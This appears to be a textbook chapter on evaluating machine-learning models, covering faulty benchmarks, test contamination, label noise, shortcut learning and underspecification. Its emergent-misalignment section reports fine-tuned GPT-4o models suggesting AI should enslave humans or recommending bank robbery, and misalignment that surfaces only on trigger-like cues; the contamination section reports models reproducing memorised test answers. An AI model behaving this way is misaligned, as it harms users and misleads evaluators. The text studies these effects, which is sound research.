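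Tests for language models have similar faults. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several models questions from fifteen *benchmarks*, or standard tests, and inspected every question that any model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was faulty. One problem began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K. Some of their errors were due to faulty questions, but after the researchers removed those questions, the models still made real mistakes on simple problems. Many people had assumed that the remaining errors were the test's fault, which made the real mistakes easy to dismiss.

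Such faults can last for years. People rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after its release, and they often build new benchmarks from old ones, copying the errors (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026).

### When experts regrade the models

Harder questions are harder to write and grade correctly. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks and decide whether each apparent mistake came from the model, the question, the reference answer or the grading program. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight, and the grading program gave no credit even though this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. After the review, the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rose on all six benchmarks.

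| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These increases have different causes. On PRISM-Physics, removing 26 questions could have raised the score to 18% at most, so nearly all the rest of the increase came from better grading. On CMT-Benchmark, the team removed one question and kept the same grading method, but physicists had repaired 29 of the remaining questions.

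The result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is the least certain. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed every time, so any faulty question that the model "passed" stayed in. If the model had failed all 86 removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised the score from 47% to about 82%. The increase is justified only if those questions were faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives some independent support. It found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam, without selecting questions that models had failed. That rate is high, but well below the 86 of 202 removed here.

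Grading can go wrong even for computer code, which seems easier to grade because a program can run it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. For each one, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Three software engineers checked each problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

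That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

### Reused and leaked tests

A public benchmark is a test set that thousands of people use repeatedly. In principle, somebody can score above chance on one without learning anything about the task. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions with secret answers, and reports a score for each list of answers submitted. A person submits 101 random lists. Whenever a list scores below half, she reverses all its answers. Then she takes a majority vote of the lists on each question. The resulting list will score about 60%, although she has never read a question, and on new questions she would be right half the time.

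By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing image classifiers by their ImageNet scores for years, and some worried that the scores had become meaningless. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new ImageNet test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old test also gained most on the new one. If researchers had only been selecting lucky models, those gains should have shrunk or vanished. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, and that reusing the old test had done little to inflate the scores.

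Language models have a more serious problem, *contamination*. They learn from text collected from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers are often posted. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of the official solutions from memory. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

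One way to measure contamination is to reword the questions. A model that can do arithmetic should do about as well on a reworded problem, while a model that has memorised the original may not. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After that training, the models' scores had risen 18.7 percentage points more on the original wording than on the reworded questions. Models trained only on legitimate examples showed no such gain.

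Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and on the reworded ones. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They concluded that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts. But the models were older ones, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the method does not detect a model that has memorised reworded questions.

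*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have had only pretraining, and found that one had memorised much more than the rest. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example" as "examble".

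The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking a model wrong on every question it had reproduced. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This method is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates its ability to program. The method can also be too lenient, since a model may remember an answer without writing it out in the experiment. Even so, we can't tell from the original scores which of these models would do best on new questions.

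### Testing a model and testing the algorithm that made it

A held-out score, even a perfect one, measures only one trained model. Researchers often want to claim more, for instance that a learning algorithm works well on a certain kind of problem. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that this broader claim needs far more data. They define an algorithm's error as the average true error of the models it would produce from all the training sets of a given size that researchers might have collected.

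An algorithm might produce an excellent model from nine training sets out of ten and a useless one from the tenth. Testing one of the excellent models on a million new cases would establish that it is excellent, but would not show that the algorithm sometimes fails. Detecting that would require training the algorithm on many separate training sets.

Luo and Barber consider *black-box* tests, in which people may run the algorithm as often as they like, on real or invented data, but may not examine how it works. Suppose we want to show that its error is below some threshold τ, and accept a probability α of passing an algorithm that does not meet it. Let n be the size of one training set, N the number of examples we have, R the algorithm's actual error, and R_max the highest error that any model could have. When N is large, the probability that a test passes the algorithm is at most about

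α × (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n).

For example, suppose a yes/no task has two equally common answers and a perfect rule exists, and α is 5%. We only want to show that the algorithm beats a coin toss, so τ is 0.5. If the algorithm always produces a perfect model, R is 0 and the formula reduces to 5% × 2^(N/n). Even then, with barely more data than one training set, we have at most about a 10% chance of showing that the algorithm beats a coin toss. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on four fifths of the data, so N/n is 1.25 and the chance is at most about 12%. Any two of the five models share most of their training examples, so training five models isn't equivalent to having five separate training sets.

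A simple test does almost as well as any black-box test can. We split the data into separate batches, train a new model on each, and test each model on one further example. Each batch gives one independent trial of the algorithm, so the reasoning behind the rule of three applies. To show that the algorithm's error rate is below 10%, we need about 29 batches without a mistake.

An algorithm is *stable* if its models change little when we remove one training example. Luo and Barber prove that assuming stability doesn't avoid this limit unless the assumption is strong enough to imply that all the models have nearly the same error, in which case testing one of them is enough anyway. For some simple methods, people can also avoid the limit by studying how the algorithm works.

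A company that only wants to use one particular model can ignore this limit. But if it retrains its spam filter every month, it needs to test each new filter, because last month's test only covered last month's filter.

### What an average hides

Two models can have the same accuracy and fail in different ways. Suppose one model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked, while another always gets the same 3% of questions wrong and the rest right. Asking again will usually correct a mistake by the first model, but it will never correct one by the second.

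*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, shows how much scores can change with the number of correct answers required. It has 136 families of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on every one of four tries, the five averaged 85.8%.

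To meet that requirement, a model must get all sixteen answers in a family right. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would do this in only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in fewer families. If the overall error is about 3% and all of it falls in about 14% of the families, the models would be wrong about one time in five within those families. The best models are therefore very reliable on most of these questions and unreliable on a few, which their average accuracy doesn't show.

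Most of the difficult questions involved pictures, and visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. The researchers have kept 432 of the 544 questions private to prevent contamination.

Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail at everyday tasks. Still, consistency matters whenever a model has to do many things in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, a 23-step task will fail slightly more often than it succeeds.

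### What a good score establishes

Suppose the engineer with the spam filter draws 2,000 messages at random from all the mail her company received in March. Two people check every label, and nobody has used these messages to build or choose the filter. The filter gets 12 of them wrong. She can then say with 95% confidence that its error rate on all the March mail is between about 0.3% and 1%.

She doesn't need to assume anything about spam or the filter. The no-free-lunch theorems don't undermine her conclusion, because she drew the test messages at random from the mail it is about. To apply the figure to April, she has to assume that April's mail will be similar to March's, which the March test can't show.

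She can also compare two filters, often with fewer examples than she would need to measure either one precisely. Suppose a second filter gets 30 of the same 2,000 messages wrong, including 5 that the first also got wrong. The filters then disagree about 32 messages, and the first is right about 25 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 500 tests. A few wrong labels barely affect this comparison, because when both filters give the same answer to a mislabelled message, the wrong label changes both scores equally.

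## Experiments that change the training data

A held-out test can show how often a spam filter is wrong, but not why. If the filter flags too many messages from banks, the cause may be wrong labels, a shortage of bank messages in the training data, or the learning algorithm. An engineer who suspects the labels can correct them, train a second filter in exactly the same way, and compare the two. If the second filter no longer flags too many bank messages, the wrong labels were the cause.

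Training usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Researchers therefore train several models on each version of the data if they can. The versions should also differ in only one respect, but removing every message from a bank, for example, also makes the training set smaller. To separate the two effects, the engineer needs a third filter, trained after removing the same number of other messages. In the experiment in which networks memorised random labels, the versions differed only in their labels.

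### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose people label messages as spam or not spam, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If three people label the same message, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%. With eleven people, it is about 1.2%. A learning algorithm can benefit in the same way without anyone taking a vote. If the training data contain eleven nearly identical advertisements and the model has to treat them alike, it makes the fewest training errors by giving them all their most common label.

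This works only if the errors are independent. If everyone in the company thinks a certain newsletter is spam, all eleven copies carry the same wrong label, and a million copies would be no better. Real errors are often a mixture of independent and shared ones. If everybody mislabels the same 5% of messages, the majority label is wrong for at least that 5%, however many people vote. A test set labelled by the same people won't reveal the problem.

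Early experiments showed how much random error a network can tolerate. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network still got more than 90% of the test digits right. For each correctly labelled seven, about 10 of the 100 random labels are also "7", so "7" appears about 11 times and each other digit about 10 times. A difference that small is reliable only in a large sample, and the network needed more training data as the noise increased.

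Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version for errors that are spread evenly over the wrong labels. With K possible labels, certain networks approach the lowest possible true error as the data grow, as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten labels the limit is 90%. If 89% of labels are wrong, the right label is still the most common, at 11% compared with about 9.9% for each wrong one.

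### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Developers now train many language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each one with a reference answer, and training makes the matching answers more likely. If the reference answer is wrong, training rewards the wrong answers that match it.

In 2025 some researchers reported that wrong answers in the training data hardly mattered. Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 came within 5% of the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers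 but only one on record. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised a right answer because it was written in an unfamiliar form.

Zhu and Kang then used two OpenAI models to search the whole set for right answers, and removed 16.4% of the problems. They read 100 of the final decisions and found no mistakes, so by the rule of three the error rate is probably below 3%. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave 9% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on correct answers. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box, as the instructions required, so the earlier result had depended on right answers that nobody had noticed.

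The remaining errors were wrong answers that the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had produced earlier, rather than random ones, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

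Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about checkers that make random mistakes. They define J as the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 70% of right programs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. In their mathematical model, training eventually eliminates wrong answers whenever J is above zero, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If J is zero, the language model being trained doesn't improve, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. When they trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the checker's verdicts, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

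These results fit together if we calculate J for each problem separately. Rad and colleagues treat each verdict as independently random, so a right answer that fails on one attempt may pass on the next. When the reference answer is wrong, right answers fail every time and a particular wrong answer always passes. J is then negative for that problem, even if its average across problems is well above zero, and further training on the problem makes the wrong answer more likely.

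### Removing the strongest storms

A training set may also lack the cases that matter most. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from an AI weather model's training data and tested the model on even stronger ones. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record contains no example.

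The model, FourCastNet, takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a forecast for several days. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa); lower pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics corresponds roughly to a Category 3 to 5 storm. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They prepared five training sets.

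| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| noTC | All samples with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data | Much too weak |
| Rand | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without such low pressures | About as good as Full |
| noWP | Samples with such low pressures in the tropical Western Pacific | In that region, between noTC and Full |
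| noNA | Samples with such low pressures in the tropical North Atlantic | In that region, between noTC and Full |

For each set, the researchers trained five models from different random parameters, 25 in all. Each model took about a week to train on four powerful processors. They tested the models on the 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. They ran every forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in measuring today's weather can grow into large ones in a forecast.

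Forecasts of Hurricane Lee show the difference. In 2023, Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. For each training set, five models were each run from 51 starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts. In almost all the forecasts from the Full and Rand models, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In all 255 from the noTC models, Lee weakened at first, then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days.

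The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a fairly weak storm, the noTC models predicted its strengthening with some skill for about a day, until the real storm approached 988 hPa. After that, the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. The Rand models had just as little training data and did well, so the smaller training set cannot explain the failure.

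Neither the usual scores nor the forecasts themselves revealed this failure. The noTC models forecast the world's weather about as well as the others, and did equally well on weaker storms and on the paths of the strong ones. All 255 runs predicted that Lee would stay moderate, and forecasters often take agreement between runs from different starting conditions as a sign that a forecast is reliable. Sun and colleagues call this kind of *false negative*, or missed danger, the worst error for people who have to decide whether to evacuate.

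The noTC training set contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but they didn't help. Tropical storms get their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature differences between air masses. Low pressure therefore goes with strong wind much more consistently in the tropics. Examples from another ocean helped far more. The noWP models had no strong Western Pacific storms in their training data, but they still predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and they did about as well as the Full models on three of them. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that other AI weather models can similarly predict extreme rainfall that is new to one region but common elsewhere.

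The experiment also casts doubt on some researchers' hope that building physical laws into a model would help it forecast unfamiliar extremes. One such law is that the forces on the wind nearly balance in a real tropical storm, above the lowest layer of air. Near the storm's centre, the Full models' forecasts violated this balance about as badly as the noTC models' did, yet the Full models forecast the storms' strength much better. The missing examples are therefore probably the main reason for the noTC models' failure, rather than the missing balance.

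This is strong evidence about FourCastNet and tropical storms. The researchers expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they tested only one model and one kind of event. Stronger heat waves, for instance, might be easier to predict from weaker ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that they improved forecasts in several respects. But that study removed nothing from the training data, so it doesn't show what the models would do with a storm stronger than any in the record. Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather.

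### Narrow training with broad effects

Changes to training data can also affect behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated to them. Developers often adapt a finished language model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

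Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, which a held-out test made of more programming tasks would not have revealed.

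In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect. At first, models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not show it either, which suggested that the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers,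 misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and about 40 safe examples seemed to restore it. But they then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so their comparison had changed both the quality of the advice and its length. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

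Changing the training data to prevent misalignment can also hide it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. But when the researchers told it to write its answers inside a Python template like those in the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%. Some models trained on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code also gave misaligned answers when a question contained cues resembling the insecure code data. GPT-4.1 did the same after training on the "educational" code, which had not seemed to cause misalignment in the original study.

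In another of their experiments, one fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A low rate on general questions therefore does not rule out a higher one on questions that resemble the harmful examples. This matters for other tests of mixed data, such as the one in *Activation Oracles*, which reports that only one of six models showed significant misalignment when half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat.

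How often the effect appears depends heavily on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. The average score, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models were not consistently better or worse. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and these models hardly changed.

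Ministral, at one extreme, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. Qwen3.8-27B, at the other extreme, barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method adjusted fewer parts of it than of the other models. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

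### Competing explanations

The matched controls are good evidence that the harmful examples cause the change, but it is less clear why the change spreads so far. Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or *personas*, from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad car advice, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the new examples. The same character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery. In support, the researchers found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that increased misalignment when strengthened and reduced it when weakened. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding such a pattern before any fine-tuning.

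Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training prompts, using the numbers the original model computes internally when it processes them. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found no consistent relation when they instead instructed the original models to act evil. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code with the same content also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

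These results count against the idea that fine-tuning turns a model into one evil character that behaves the same way everywhere. They don't rule out a persona that appears only in certain contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. Similarity is also an incomplete explanation. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and their measure of distance did not predict these changes. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the explanations on different data, models and training methods, so the existing results don't show which is right.

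## Experiments that test which pattern a model has learned

Retraining a model on changed data can show what caused its behaviour, but most people who rely on a model can't retrain it. They want to know which pattern the finished model uses. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and none of the other photographs shows any grass. "It has the shape of a cow" and "there is grass" then fit the labels equally well. Testing the model on more photographs from the same collection won't show which pattern it uses, because the cows in those stand on grass too. The test needs photographs, found or made, in which only one of the two patterns is present.

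| Photograph | Answer from "cow shape" | Answer from "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | cow | cow |
| Living room | no cow | no cow |
| Cow on a beach | cow | no cow |
| Empty meadow | no cow | cow |

### Ways to make the patterns disagree

An engineer can change one feature of a case and hold the rest fixed, for instance by cutting a cow out of a photo of a meadow and pasting it into a photo of a beach. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the missing grass or the jagged outline of the pasted cow, so she should also paste the cow into a photo of another meadow as a control. This method tests only the features that somebody thought to change.

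Data from another source can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. A model that relies on grass will probably do worse on photographs from a country with dry pastures. But a score can fall for other reasons, such as blurrier pictures or different labels, and a shortcut that also works there won't lower the score.

If the test set already contains some photographs of cows on beaches, the engineer can score those separately. She needs a record of the background in each photograph and enough beach photographs to give a reliable score. With only ten, one mistake changes the score by ten percentage points.

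She can also train several models that differ only in their random starting parameters and compare their answers on unusual photographs. Where two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the training data was not enough to determine which. If all the models rely on grass, though, they will agree on the same wrong answers.

### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested the networks on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of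 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when each hospital was tested alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A model could therefore do well on the combined test by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

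We can calculate how well a rule that uses only the hospital would rank X-rays in the combined test. Roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with roughly 20% of those without it, so the rule ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the probability that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and so that the rule ranks them correctly without guessing, is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In about a quarter of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess, which adds about 0.12. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ignores the image.

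A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. It could identify the hospital from the metal token that technicians use to mark left or right, but also from most other parts of the image.

To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between sets.

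| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the models did equally well at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The more it helped, the better the models did at familiar hospitals, but they did no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain whether the shortcut made them worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

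Even a model trained for a single hospital could predict pneumonia partly from where an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

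### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

In 2020 many teams built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all the positive cases from one collection and all the negative cases from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their negative cases came from the NIH. The models did very well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain.

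Such a loss does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of patients from the same institution. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss they found. Simpler models lost just as much, and the loss remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

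They then swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. This cut the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative image by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds sharply.

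Some shortcuts were also available in the Spanish X-rays. The patient's position differed between positive and negative cases in both pairs of collections, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either pair. Part of the score on the Spanish X-rays may therefore have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on outside data is not enough, and that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

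Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that a team audited hundreds of models and found that changing the architecture had little effect, while better data had a large one. The team advises every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative cases. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says shortcuts are a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use. It also warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

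Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not look for.

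### Identical training, different models

When several models fit the training data equally well, chance may determine which one training produces. When the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on its single example, gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its starting value. If two runs start with w₂ at 0.3 and −0.4, both models fit the example perfectly and agree on every input whose second number is zero. But for the input (0.8, 0.6), the first model predicts 0.98 and the second predicts 0.56.

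In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave very differently on other data. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They tested all 50 models on ordinary and damaged pictures.

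| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more pictures, was more accurate on the damaged pictures, but its accuracy still varied much more on some of them than on ordinary ones.

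Language models showed the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human judgements about equally well. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. In some models the ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3, although the training task required neither behaviour.

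Small subgroups make such comparisons difficult. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that recognises skin conditions, and their accuracy for some skin types varied a good deal. To see how much of this was chance, they randomly shuffled the skin type labels among the test images and measured the variation again. The real variation was larger than they would expect from chance for one skin type, which had 798 images, but they could not tell for another, which had only 109.

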